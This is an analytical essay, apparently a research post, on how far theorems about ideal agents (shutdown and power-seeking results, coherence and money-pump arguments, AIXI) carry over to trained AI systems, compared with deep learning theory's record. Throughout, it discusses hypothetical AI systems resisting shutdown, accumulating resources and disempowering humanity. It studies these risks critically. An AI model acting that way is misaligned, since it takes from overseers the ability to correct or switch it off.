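# How much weight AI alignment arguments about ideal agents deserve, given the record of deep learning theory

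## What it means to argue from an ideal agent to a real one

AI alignment research tries to make artificial intelligence systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Several of its best-known arguments for expecting danger begin with mathematics about ideal agents, whose choices never conflict with one another, who always take the best available action, or who have unlimited computing power. No such agent exists, so how much the arguments establish about real AI systems depends on how much those systems have in common with the ideal ones, and researchers disagree about this.

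One example is an inference about shutdown. Suppose an AI system has an unknown goal. Whatever the goal is, the system will usually achieve more of it by staying on, since a system that is off achieves nothing further. Therefore, a capable AI system will resist attempts to switch it off.

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) gave this idea a mathematical form. Their agent moves between the states of a fully specified world, and a reward function assigns a number to each state. They proved that, under certain conditions on the layout of the world, most reward functions make it best to avoid shutdown. This is because shutdown is a single state with no exit, while the agent could settle in many other states. Shuffling the rewards among the states will therefore usually put the highest reward somewhere other than shutdown. They warned that designers who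 plan to deactivate a misbehaving agent might find that the agent prevents it.

This inference has three steps. The first is a result about an ideal case, that for most reward functions the best possible behaviour includes avoiding shutdown. The second is an assumption that the systems people build are close enough to the ideal case, in the relevant respect, for the result to carry over. The third is the conclusion that trained systems will tend to resist shutdown. A *limit argument* is an argument that infers something about real AI systems from a result about an ideal agent or an infinite system, and the assumption in its second step is its *bridge assumption*. A proof can settle the initial result, but most of the disagreement is about the bridge assumption, which is a claim about machines and how people train them.

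In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) finds the same gap in a widely used definition of instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same means, such as staying in operation and gaining resources. He separates the claim that certain means would help with a wide range of goals ("Goal Realization") from the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would pursue those means ("Goal Pursuit"). Money would help with many of Thorstad's own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. He adds that an argument for catastrophe needs the even stronger claim that the agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently.

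### When a limit describes the finite cases

A limit is the value that a quantity approaches as another quantity grows without end. Some limits describe ordinary finite cases well. Suppose a bank pays 6% interest a year on £100. If it pays once, at the end of the year, the saver has £106.00. If it pays in twelve monthly portions, each portion also earns interest, and the saver ends with £106.17. Daily portions give £106.18, and so does the limit of infinitely many portions, to the nearest penny. No bank makes infinitely many payments, but a saver who used the limiting formula for a daily account would be wrong by a small fraction of a penny.

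Other limits mislead. Suppose a gambler bets £1 on a fair coin and doubles the stake after every loss, stopping at the first win. With unlimited money and time, the gambler is certain to win eventually and finish £1 ahead. With only enough money for ten bets, which is £1,023, the gambler wins £1 in 1,023 cases out of 1,024 and loses everything in the remaining case, so the average gain is exactly zero. As the money increases to cover twenty bets, or two hundred, the chance of finishing ahead approaches certainty, as in the infinite case, but the average gain stays at zero instead of approaching £1. Whether the infinite case is a good guide therefore depends on which property is being studied.

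Whether an ideal case describes real ones also depends on how the real ones approach it. Norton (2012), in *Approximation and Idealization*, stretches a ball of radius 1 in two ways. If he cuts the ball in half and inserts an ever longer cylinder between the halves, making a capsule, the ratio of surface area to volume approaches 2. If he stretches the whole ball lengthwise into an ever longer ellipsoid, the ratio approaches 3π/4, or about 2.36. Both sequences have the same limit, an infinitely long cylinder of radius 1, whose ratio is 2. The infinite cylinder therefore gives approximately the right ratio for long capsules but not for long ellipsoids. This could not be predicted from the infinite cylinder alone, without knowing how the finite shapes approach it.

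Ideal agents raise the same difficulty, because a complete theory of the ideal agent does not settle whether real systems approach it like the capsule or like the ellipsoid. Philosophers of science have studied the general problem, and *Unlocking Limits* uses the term "limit keys" for rules that carry a feature over from a limiting model to the real system it represents. A bridge assumption is a rule of this kind for AI systems.

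### How developers train a neural network

A neural network is a formula with a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Developers adjust them by gradient descent. They start with random weights, feed in an example and compute a loss, which measures how far the output is from the desired one. For each weight, they calculate whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply. They then move every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeat with new examples.

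A toy network has a single weight *w* that multiplies its input, and it should output 6 when the input is 2. With *w* = 1 the output is 2 and the squared error is 16. The slope of the error is −16, so *w* should rise. With a step size of 0.05 it moves to 1.8, and the error falls to 5.76. Further steps bring *w* towards 3, where the error is zero. A modern language model has billions of weights, and its developers cannot work out in advance what rule the weights will encode.

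The Objective Satisfaction Assumption, as *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) calls it, is that a finished network does whatever minimises the loss. The paper describes three errors that break this assumption. The network may be unable to represent the best solution, the training data are a finite and imperfect sample of the situations it will meet, and the search through possible weights stops before it reaches the best ones. The assumption is therefore exact only in the limit of unlimited capacity, perfect data and unlimited computation.

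In reinforcement learning, the agent receives a reward, a number that depends on how things go, rather than a desired output to copy. *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) gives the example of tic-tac-toe, where the agent gets +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, such as where to play on a given board. An optimal policy obtains the highest achievable expected reward in a given environment. A computer can find one for tic-tac-toe in moments, but Turner and colleagues themselves note that learned policies for complex tasks are rarely optimal, even when they are superhuman.

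A utility function also assigns numbers, but it assigns them to outcomes to describe an agent's preferences. An agent maximises expected utility if it always picks the option with the highest average utility, weighting each outcome by its probability. Tarsney (2025) points out in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that this does not restrict what the agent's final goals can be, since any ranking of outcomes will do. Utility is easy to confuse with reward, which is a signal that developers use to adjust the weights. A utility function describes what a trained system ends up pursuing, if the system has one at all.

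The two can differ even when training goes well. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, give the example of an agent trained to reach a coin in the video game CoinRun. During training, the coin was always at the end of the level. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the end of the level. "Reach the coin" and "reach the end" fitted the training data equally well, and training happened to produce an agent that went to the end. A training method's inductive bias is its tendency to find some solutions rather than others that fit the training data equally well.

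### What the bridge assumption has to carry

Krakovna and Kramar also make an explicit bridge assumption for the shutdown result, which is that a trained agent has acquired some goal compatible with the rewards it received in training. They then place the agent in a new situation where it can shut down or carry on. If there are *n* states that the agent could reach and keep returning to, at least *n*/(*n*+1) of the compatible goals favour carrying on, or at least nine in ten when *n* is nine.

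The fraction holds only on assumptions that Krakovna and Kramar list at the end of their paper:

- the agent learns a goal during training;
- training picks that goal at random from the compatible ones;
- the world has finitely many states and actions;
- rewards are never negative;
- the agent gives great weight to the future;
- no state from training is reachable from the new situation.

The random pick looks like the weakest of these, because an inductive bias makes the choice non-random. A bias might favour goals that permit shutdown or goals that resist it, and we cannot tell which by counting the compatible goals.

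Thorstad makes a related objection to Turner and colleagues, whose model does not include training. In his example, he can help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her. Most ways of rearranging his values over those four outcomes would make him a criminal, but this is no reason to expect a crime, because his upbringing did not give him values at random. This is a good objection to arguments that only count possible values. It is reassuring only to the extent that training an AI system resembles a decent upbringing, which is again an empirical question.

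### Three families of ideal agent

The oldest family of results concerns coherence. An agent is coherent if its choices maximise the expected value of a single utility function. The results show that an agent whose choices break certain consistency rules can end up accepting a sure loss, and some writers infer that strong optimisation will eliminate such agents. Tarsney mentions this argument but doubts it.

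Results about optimal policies, including the shutdown theorem, describe what the best-performing behaviour looks like across many reward functions. They assume the agent already has the best policy and leave out how it might have learned it.

AIXI is Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal reinforcement learner. It considers every computer program that could be producing its observations, gives more weight to shorter ones, and takes the action with the highest expected future reward. In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2015) present it as a proposed answer to how one could solve artificial intelligence with infinite computation. They prove that no algorithm can compute even a nearly optimal policy of this kind.

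### Four ways to read a limit argument

Even if the result about the ideal agent is correct, someone who cites it could be making any of at least four claims about real systems. Different observations count against each claim.

The boldest reading is a *literal prediction* that capable AI systems will behave as the ideal agent does. For example, a capable system will prevent its own shutdown if given the opportunity. If capable systems routinely accepted shutdown when they could avoid it, that would be strong evidence against this reading. Its defenders could not blame small imperfections in the systems, because they assumed that such imperfections make no difference. Even an ideal agent may not perform best in our world. AIXI is optimal in the sense that no agent can beat it in one environment without doing worse than it in another. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) observes that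 nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI, because a system that starts out with knowledge of our world would drive better.

An *attractor* is a state towards which a process tends to move from many starting points, whether or not it arrives. If the ideal agent is read as an attractor, present systems may be far from ideal, but training or competition pushes them towards it. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) raise a similar worry in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, warning that training on downstream outcomes risks "implicit agency", meaning goal-directed behaviour that no designer specified. One incoherent or docile system is weak evidence against this reading. If developers kept increasing the pressure over a long series of systems, and those systems came no closer to the ideal agent or settled somewhere else, that would cast serious doubt on it.

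A safety engineer may care less about what is likely than about what a safeguard must withstand, and may therefore treat the ideal agent as a *worst case*. Part of Tarsney's account of the risk argument is of this kind. It holds that if agents tend by default to seek power, developers should not be extremely confident, before deployment, that they have trained that tendency out. Reports of well-behaved models are weak evidence against such a claim. Stronger evidence would show that real systems cannot come near the ideal, or that the worst outcomes have other sources, such as blunders an ideal agent would never make. A worst case also has no probability attached, which limits what it can show about how likely a catastrophe is.

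Finally, the ideal agent may indicate a *direction*. As systems become more capable, they become more like it in some stated respect, but how far they will go is left open. *2006* (2007), an essay on the history and prospects of AI, treats AIXI this way, as a "yardstick" for scaled-down, practical systems. Tarsney's conclusion is of the same type. He holds that the usefulness of power may predict little in general, because it is often impossible to rank an agent's options by power without knowing its goals, but that it predicts more for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power. Researchers can test a claim about direction by measuring models of increasing capability. A flat or reversed trend would count against the claim, even if every model occasionally resisted shutdown. An attractor could explain a rising trend, though a trend may also stop when developers change their methods.

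An argument can look stronger than it is if its author defends it as a worst case but draws a conclusion that only a literal prediction would support.

### The question that deep learning theory raises

Deep learning theory, the mathematical study of how neural networks learn, has also argued from ideal cases to real ones. Theorists studied infinitely wide networks and other limiting cases to draw conclusions about the finite networks that people train, and several of those conclusions were wrong. Some researchers take this record as a reason to heavily discount arguments from ideal agents. Others reply that those arguments never relied on a literal prediction that real agents will behave like ideal ones, and defend them as claims about attractors, worst cases or directions.

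A discount would affect predictions of safety as well as predictions of danger. Bengio and colleagues argue that a certain kind of AI predictor would be safe. Its developers would train it to approximate the probabilities that a perfect reasoner would assign after seeing the evidence. This argument also depends on the trained system being close enough to its ideal in the respects that matter for safety. The question is how far a record of failed limits in one field should change anyone's confidence in such arguments, alarming or reassuring, and whether the answer differs between the four readings.

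## What the results about ideal agents prove

A bridge assumption can carry over only what a result establishes, and writers on AI risk have sometimes relied on results that nobody has proved. The clearest case is coherence, where arguments usually start with an example called a money pump.

### The money pump

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay a dollar to swap what it has for something it prefers. It starts with A. A trader offers it C in exchange for A and a dollar, and it accepts because it prefers C to A. The trader then offers B for C and a dollar, and finally A for B and a dollar. The agent accepts both offers. It now has A again and is three dollars poorer, and the trader can start another round.

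One strategy dominates another if it is better in some respect that the agent cares about and worse in none. Refusing every trade would have left the agent with the same item and three more dollars, so the agent followed a dominated strategy. Many writers have built a general argument on examples like this:

1. Any agent that does not maximise expected utility is liable to follow dominated strategies.
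2. Sufficiently advanced AI systems will not follow dominated strategies.
3. Therefore, sufficiently advanced AI systems will maximise expected utility.

They usually add that such systems will acquire resources and resist shutdown.

### What the axioms guarantee

The best-known theorem behind this argument comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. It concerns preferences between lotteries, which are options that yield various outcomes with known probabilities. An agent's preferences fit the maximisation of expected utility if and only if they satisfy four axioms:

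- *Completeness*: for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- *Transitivity*: if X is at least as good as Y for the agent, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
- *Independence*: if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a gamble between X and Z to a gamble between Y and Z at the same odds.
- *Continuity*: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other gamble between X and Z is worse than Y.

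The axioms let us derive a utility function from an agent's choices. Suppose an agent likes a holiday best, then a bicycle, then nothing. We can set the utility of the holiday at 1 and of nothing at 0, and look for the gamble between the holiday and nothing that the agent finds exactly as good as the bicycle. If that gamble gives a 60% chance of the holiday, the bicycle has a utility of 0.6. The axioms then require the agent to prefer a 50% chance of the bicycle, which has an expected utility of 0.3, to a 25% chance of the holiday, which has an expected utility of 0.25.

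The agent in the money pump breaks transitivity, so no utility function fits its choices. But the theorem only connects axioms to utility functions and doesn't cover trades or losses. It therefore doesn't establish the first premise of the coherence argument, which connects the lack of a utility function to dominated strategies.

### Whether there are any coherence theorems

*There are no coherence theorems*, by the philosopher Elliott Thornley (username EJT), argues that no theorem establishes the first premise and that the premise is false. Thornley goes through the theorems that writers on AI risk cite. Leonard Savage's theorem resembles von Neumann and Morgenstern's, except that it also derives the agent's probabilities from its preferences. Dutch book arguments do involve sure losses, but the losses come from inconsistent beliefs. Suppose an agent is 60% confident that it will rain tomorrow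 and 60% confident that it will not. It will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains and 60 cents for one worth a dollar if it stays dry, so it spends $1.20 to receive exactly one dollar. Correcting its beliefs would prevent the loss without restricting its preferences.

The complete class theorem comes closest to proving the premise. It shows that a policy avoids domination exactly when it maximises expected utility under some assignment of probabilities. However, the theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

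EJT thinks an advanced agent could violate the completeness axiom. In his example, an agent has no preference between a Fabergé egg and its long-lost wedding album. If it were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make it prefer the egg, just as adding a dollar to one of two pots of ten dollar bills would make it prefer that pot. But the agent may still have no preference after we add the dollar. It then has a *preferential gap*, and no single utility function can represent its preferences.

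This agent's preferences allow it to be exploited but don't force it to be. Suppose it has the egg and a dollar. It could swap them for the album, which it likes no less, and then swap the album for the egg alone, which it likes no less than the album, ending up a dollar poorer. EJT proposes that such agents never choose anything strictly worse than an option they have already turned down. Under this rule, an agent that has given up the egg and the dollar refuses the egg alone and keeps the album.

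He proves that this rule protects the agent from every money pump that exploits incomplete preferences, and never requires it to act against a preference. The proof assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows which trades are coming, and that it can reason backwards from them. Such an agent avoids dominated strategies without maximising expected utility, so it is a counterexample to the first premise.

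The details of the rule matter. John Wentworth had earlier suggested that agents with incomplete preferences should trade only for something they strictly prefer to what they have. His rule also stops the agent from losing its dollar, but it can make the agent miss a free one. If the agent holds the egg, the trader might plan to offer the album for it, and then the egg plus a dollar for the album. An agent following Wentworth's rule refuses the first swap, so it never gets the dollar.

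### The replies to EJT

Some comments on the post dispute its title. The user habryka compared the title to announcing that there are no voting impossibility theorems because their assumptions do not always hold. EJT replied that people may call whatever they like a coherence theorem, but that the first premise is still unproved. He is right, and the more useful replies concern his rule.

Charlie Steiner argued that an agent that remembers its choices and acts consistently with them will look as if it has complete preferences. EJT partly agreed. Once the agent has chosen the egg over the album, it must treat the egg as better than a slightly damaged album, but it can still have no preference between the egg and the album with a dollar added. It will behave as though its preferences were complete only after it has made a sufficiently wide variety of choices, which may take a very long time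 or never happen.

Another commenter found a case in which the rule leads to a bad choice. Suppose an agent chooses a lottery ticket over a $50 voucher, and the ticket loses. Someone then offers the agent a $49 voucher. Under the rule, the agent can't accept it, because it is worse than the $50 voucher the agent turned down. EJT amended the rule so that it applies only if the agent has learned nothing relevant since the earlier choice.

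The assumption of foresight is harder to defend. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C, but has a preferential gap between A and C. Offered a choice between A and C, it takes C. It then pays a cent to swap C for B, and another cent to swap B for A, which it could have had for nothing at the start. An agent that knew about the later offers would have taken A immediately. Without that knowledge, EJT's rule can prevent this loss only by making the agent refuse B when it holds C, even though it prefers B. The rule was designed not to conflict with the agent's preferences in this way. EJT conceded that this money pump seems to work without foresight. He added that he had become less convinced that foresight is a reasonable assumption when predicting the behaviour of advanced AI, and that there may therefore be reason to expect such systems to have transitive preferences.

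Commenters also asked how much it would matter if completeness failed, since an agent with one trivial gap in its preferences would behave almost exactly like an expected utility maximiser. EJT answered that an agent can have any number of gaps and still avoid dominated strategies. One commenter suggested that an agent with transitive but incomplete preferences acts like a committee, in which each member has a utility function and the agent prefers A to B only if every member does. EJT thought this roughly matched a known theorem. If the suggestion is right, such an agent's preferences still have a good deal of structure, and it would prefer staying on to shutdown whenever every member did.

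The objection refutes the claim that a theorem proves advanced agents will be coherent. It doesn't refute the weaker argument that agents without memory or foresight can lose resources through inconsistent preferences if someone offers them the right trades. How strongly this pushes AI systems towards coherence depends on how often they are offered such trades, and on whether their losses lead developers or training to change them.

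### What the utility function is about

Rohin Shah, who co-authored the shutdown theorem, separately objects that even if every advanced agent maximised expected utility, we could infer nothing about its behaviour from that alone, because any behaviour maximises some utility function over whole histories of the world. For example, a robot that only twitches perfectly maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to every history in which it twitches at each moment and 0 to every other history. This robot does not seek money, power or survival.

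The same argument defends the agent in the money pump. EJT describes an agent that pays to trade vanilla ice cream for strawberry, strawberry for chocolate, and chocolate for vanilla. The agent is wasting money if it cares about flavours, but it may be getting what it wants if it cares about sequences of trades. We cannot tell whether it is following a dominated strategy until we specify what its preferences are about.

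Defenders of coherence arguments reply that the arguments rule out some behavior once we specify the agent's resources. If an agent wants things that money can buy, and does not care how it spends the money, then losing three dollars leaves it worse off, and we can't explain the loss away with a utility function like the twitching robot's. We can often identify the resources of a particular system. A bacterium searching for food has limited energy, so we could use a theorem about efficient choice to predict how it swims, and the predictions might turn out to be false. Shah accepts this. He objects to the abstract argument that an AI system is dangerous because it is intelligent, made without any assumption about what the system wants or what it uses up. That argument fails, and a better one needs evidence about the goals of particular systems.

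### The shutdown theorem

Turner and colleagues place their agent in a Markov decision process with finitely many states. The chance of reaching each next state depends only on the present state and the action taken. A discount rate sets how much later rewards count, ranging from 0, where only the next reward matters, to 1, where only the long-run average reward matters.

Their main theorem deals with an agent whose discount rate is 1. What matters about a policy is then how much of its time the agent eventually spends in each state. It might stay in one state for ever, for example, or alternate between two. Let *D* and *D*′ be two sets of these long-run patterns, both within the agent's reach. The theorem has two conditions:

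- Swapping the labels of some pairs of states turns *D*′ into part of *D*, so that *D* contains a copy of *D*′.
- The patterns in *D* and *D*′ have no states in common with any other pattern that could be the best one.

The rewards in any reward function can be shuffled among the states. The theorem is that, of all the possible shuffles, *D* contains a best pattern in at least as many as *D*′ does. This is what "most reward functions" means in the paper.

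The shutdown result follows from this. Shutdown offers a single pattern, and if the agent could settle in at least two other states, the remaining patterns include a copy of that one and others too. Turner and colleagues apply the result to the video game Pac-Man, where a player who dies stays on the "game over" screen but a player who survives has thousands of possible futures. Survival is best for most reward functions on the game's states, even though most of those functions are very different from the game's actual score.

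In a smaller example, one action shuts the agent down and the other takes it into a corridor, from which it can reach any of *k* end states and stay there. Each state's reward is an independent draw from the same continuous distribution, so ties have probability zero. The agent does not discount future rewards, so its brief visit to the corridor makes no difference. It compares *k* + 1 permanent rewards, each equally likely to be the highest. Shutdown is therefore optimal for 1/(*k* + 1) of reward functions, which is 1/4 when *k* is 3 and 1/10 when *k* is 9. Shuffling a fixed set of rewards among the states gives the same answer. When *k* is 3, there are 24 ways to assign rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 to shutdown and the other end states, and shutdown gets the 4 in 6 of them.

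These fractions depend heavily on the agent's patience. With a discount rate of 0, the agent would compare only the reward for shutdown with the reward for standing in the corridor, and would choose shutdown half the time no matter how many end states lay beyond it. The fractions also depend on how little we know about the reward function. If we know that the developers gave shutdown the highest reward, the probability that shutdown is optimal is 1.

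### Power in the technical sense

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. They measure the power of a state by the best future reward the agent could obtain from it, averaged over reward functions. If each reward is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the shutdown state has a power of 1/2, because the agent receives the same random reward at every step. The corridor with three end states has a power of 3/4, the average of the largest of three random rewards.

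In this sense, going into the corridor is power-seeking. But the option with the most power is not always optimal for most goals. Turner and colleagues construct an environment with one route that leads to three end states and a more direct route that leads to only two of them. The first route has more power, at 3/4 against 2/3, but it is optimal for only a third of reward functions and is a detour for the rest.

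"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" proves a theorem about optimal policies in finite worlds that the agent can observe completely. Later work extends versions of the theorem to some imperfect agents. The paper also conjectures, by extrapolation, that very patient optimal agents will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. It states that the theorem does not prove that superintelligent AI systems will seek power.

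### Thorstad's criticisms

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) examines whether this theorem supports the claim that AI could permanently disempower humanity. One of his complaints, about what he calls designer neutrality, is that people do not choose reward functions for AI systems by shuffling. This resembles his point about the old lady. Once an agent has a particular reward function, what it would have done under the others doesn't affect it. The count therefore matters only if developers or environments could easily have given the agent one of those others.

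This criticism is correct, so the 1/4 in the example above is not by itself the probability that a real system would favour shutdown. Turner and colleagues grant that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but add that this may be hard to do. Thorstad replies that the claim that it is hard needs its own argument, which the theorem does not provide.

Thorstad also raises the Dreamland problem. Suppose designers replace the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where the agent counts sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the same reasoning shows that most reward functions favour going there. In our example, with nine ordinary end states and ninety in Dreamland, the best state would be in Dreamland for about 91% of reward functions (90/99). Thorstad argues that this leaves defenders of the theorem with a dilemma. They can say that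 a sophisticated agent would regard all the dream states as much the same, but then counting states was never a good way to predict its behaviour. Or they can accept that the agent would go to Dreamland, but then designers have an easy way to make it harmless.

The example shows why the first option is so damaging. If the agent values all ninety dream states identically, they count as one state, and the agent enters Dreamland for 10% of reward functions instead of 91%. If it also values the nine ordinary end states identically, the figure rises to 50%. The original 91% came mostly from drawing each state's value independently, and the theorem doesn't establish how closely a real agent's values for different states are related. The second option is less damaging than Thorstad suggests. An agent in Dreamland is still running, and if people can switch off the computer it runs on, the world contains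 another shutdown state that the model left out, so designers would have to make the real machine match the model.

Thorstad's distinction between seeking some power and disempowering humanity applies here too. An agent can have power in the technical sense and still shut itself down because it ranks shutdown highest. Thorstad cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that an agent wanting to keep its options open might have reason to leave humans in charge of their own affairs, because disempowering them would leave it fewer agents to interact with. This is a fair objection to arguments that go straight from the theorem to catastrophe. It is weaker against the more modest worry that developers may be unable to switch off a misbehaving system.

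An older theorem, by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, deals with resources more directly. They modelled a universe of separate regions, in which an agent gives each region a weight and can move resources between them. They proved that the agent will strip a region of resources whenever it gains more elsewhere than it loses there. If it gives the region where humans live a weight of 1 and another region a weight of 2, it will destroy one unit of value in the first to create one in the second. Thorstad points out that the weights are an input to the model. If designers give the human region the highest weight, the same theorem implies that resources flow into it.

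His "wise fool" objection is weaker. He complains that these models treat AI systems as clever enough to take over the world but simple enough to describe with basic reinforcement learning, so that they cannot represent the reasons against doing so. But an optimal policy describes behaviour without limiting how an agent reasons, so the theorem also covers a very sophisticated thinker whose choices happen to be optimal for some reward function. A better complaint is that a trained system may not maximise any function of this kind, which is a doubt about the bridge assumption.

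Thorstad's remaining objection is that the modelled agents are amoral. He cites evidence that existing AI systems can reproduce many human moral judgements, and argues that we shouldn't assume more capable systems will lack moral understanding or motivation. His evidence bears on whether systems understand morality, but not on whether they act on that understanding. The theorem leaves the second question open, and researchers can investigate it only by studying trained systems.

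### How AIXI chooses

AIXI does not know in advance which environment it is in. Before it has observed anything, it chooses the policy π that makes the following sum as large as possible:

Σ 2^(−*K*(ν)) × *V*(π, ν), added up over every computable environment ν

*V*(π, ν) is the expected total reward of policy π in environment ν, with later rewards discounted. *K*(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies the environment. Each environment starts with a weight of 2^(−*K*(ν)), so one whose shortest program is 3 bits long has a weight of 1/8, and one whose shortest program is 5 bits long has a weight of 1/32. As observations arrive, environments in which they were more probable gain weight relative to the others.

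Suppose AIXI has two levers and considers only two environments. In the first, which takes 3 bits to specify, the left lever gives a reward of 1 and the right gives nothing. In the second, which takes 5 bits, the rewards are reversed. Pulling left has a weighted reward of 1/8 and pulling right has 1/32, so AIXI pulls left. If it gets no reward, it rules out the first environment and pulls right from then on.

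Program length depends on the programming language, or more formally on the choice of universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. On another machine, the first environment might take 6 bits and the second 2, and AIXI would start with the right lever.

For a system that only makes predictions, this choice has a limited effect. Solomonoff induction, the predictor AIXI builds on, makes a finite number of mistakes on any predictable sequence of bits, and changing the machine adds at most a constant to the bound on that number. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that no such guarantee is possible for AIXI. Unlike a predictor, which sees the next bit whatever it guessed, an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes.

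### When AIXI never finds out

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show how seriously a bad prior can affect AIXI. For any computable policy, such as sitting still, they construct a universal Turing machine whose prior gives a large weight to one environment. That environment behaves exactly as AIXI would otherwise have expected as long as the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever if the agent deviates. They call this a dogmatic prior.

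Rewards lie between 0 and 1. Suppose the punishing environment has a weight of 0.5 and AIXI's original mixture of environments has a weight of 0.05. After rescaling, AIXI is about 91% confident that it will be punished for deviating. Even if deviating would earn the maximum reward of 1 under the original mixture, the expected reward for deviating would be only about 0.09. If AIXI expects a reward of 0.2 for sitting still, it will sit still. Its observations can never change its mind, because the punishing environment and the original mixture make the same predictions for as long as it obeys. It will give up the policy only if it comes to expect very little reward from it.

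They also construct an indifference prior for an AIXI that cares only about a fixed number of steps (its lifetime). The machine that defines this prior scrambles each action with a hidden random bit, so nothing AIXI does in those steps affects what it expects to observe, and every policy is optimal. They acknowledge that this machine is highly artificial. Its shortest program is longer than AIXI's lifetime, and the construction stops working if the lifetime increases while the machine stays the same.

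These results undermine the senses in which AIXI was supposed to be the best possible agent. In one sense, AIXI is optimal because no agent can beat it in one environment without doing worse in another. Leike and Hutter prove that, across all computable environments, every policy has this property, including doing nothing. Another sense relies on Shane Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, which averages an agent's rewards over all environments using the same kind of weights as AIXI. If the weights come from a different machine, AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum, and any computable policy can score arbitrarily close to the maximum. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a "relative theory", although it may still serve as a gold standard for AI.

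There are two natural ways to respond. The first is to restrict the choice of machine. A programming language with a built-in punishment for disobedience looks contrived, so we might require that the machine be easy to simulate on some reference machine. But as *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* notes, we then have to choose the reference machine. The second is to make the agent explore. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks an environment at random according to its current weights and acts for a while as if that environment were real. In the example above, the agent would ignore the threat about one time in eleven and discover that no punishment followed. However, an agent that explores like this is no longer AIXI, and it will be punished if the threat is real.

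The dogmatic prior shows that AIXI's behaviour is not determined until someone specifies the machine as well as the rewards. It does not show that an ideal learner would typically be timid or stupid. The machine plays the same role for AIXI that inductive bias plays for a neural network, since it decides which hypotheses the learner favours before it has evidence. Even with unlimited computation, AIXI needs such a bias, and experience may not correct a bad one.

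### The bridge assumption that each result needs

- **Coherence.** Training, competition or the system's own reasoning removes preferences that could lead to dominated strategies, including preferential gaps. The system's preferences also concern outcomes or resources that we can specify in advance, so that maximising expected utility rules some behaviour out.
- **Optimal policies.** The trained system behaves sufficiently like an optimal policy for some reward function, and gives enough weight to the distant future. The process that gave it this function does not favour shutdown strongly enough to outweigh the larger number of alternatives.
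- **AIXI.** Real learners resemble AIXI in the behaviour at issue, and that behaviour either does not depend on the choice of machine or follows from a machine whose biases resemble theirs. If the argument assumes that the agent acts well in the environment it is actually in, the agent must also explore enough to correct its mistakes.

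## How deep learning theory's predictions fared

Experimenters have tested many of deep learning theory's bridge assumptions, which concerned networks that anyone with modest hardware could train. Assumptions linking AIXI to trained systems are harder to test, because nobody can build AIXI and make the comparison.

### Bounds on the errors of a trained network

A network generalises if it does well on examples outside its training data. Learning theorists' standard way to guarantee this was to prove a *generalisation bound* for the network's hypothesis class, the set of all rules it could encode. Under such a bound, the error rate on new data is, with high probability, at most the error rate on the training data plus a penalty. The penalty grows with the complexity of the class and shrinks as the number of training examples, *m*, increases.

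The VC dimension is one measure of the complexity of a class of rules. It is the largest number of points that the rules can sort into two groups in every possible way. Straight lines can separate three points in a plane in all eight ways, provided the points do not lie in a row. They cannot separate any four points in all sixteen ways, so their VC dimension is 3.

Nagarajan and Kolter's *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (2019) gives the penalty in a standard bound of this type as roughly *dh*/√*m*, for a network with *d* layers of *h* units trained on *m* images. With 5 layers of 1,024 units and 32,768 training images, the penalty is about 28, ignoring constant factors. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the bound is *vacuous*, meaning it rules nothing out. For this network, the penalty would fall below 1 only with more than 26 million images.

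Lawrence Chan (2026), in *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, recalls that this was awkward for the field. If such bounds were roughly tight, a network with even 100,000 weights should have been useless on new data. By the mid-2010s, networks with tens of millions of weights were beating every other method at recognising images. The bounds were still true, because they set only an upper limit on the error, and a high upper limit doesn't show that the error itself is high.

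Theorists hoped to repair the bounds by showing that gradient descent can reach only simple rules, a much smaller class than the network can encode. Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues tested this in 2016, in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. As Chan describes the experiments, they trained several networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, after replacing the labels with random ones, so that a photograph of a frog might be labelled "truck". The networks still reached a training loss near zero, and took only 1.5 to 3.5 times as long as with the correct labels. On ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes, a network matched 95.2% of the random labels in its training set, compared with the 0.1% expected from guessing. Standard methods of discouraging memorisation made little difference.

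A network that has memorised random labels for CIFAR-10 has an error rate near 0 on its training photographs but about 0.9 on new ones, because random labels contain no information about new photographs. Any valid bound on the gap between training error and error on new data must allow for this. If the bound depends only on the network's design, the training method and the number of examples, it stays the same when we restore the correct labels, so it still allows for a gap of at least 0.9 even though the network now generalises well.

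Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with only 2*n* + *d* weights can memorise any labelling of *n* examples that consist of *d* numbers each. For the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, which have 3,072 numbers each, that is about 103,000 weights.

### Bounds that grow with the data

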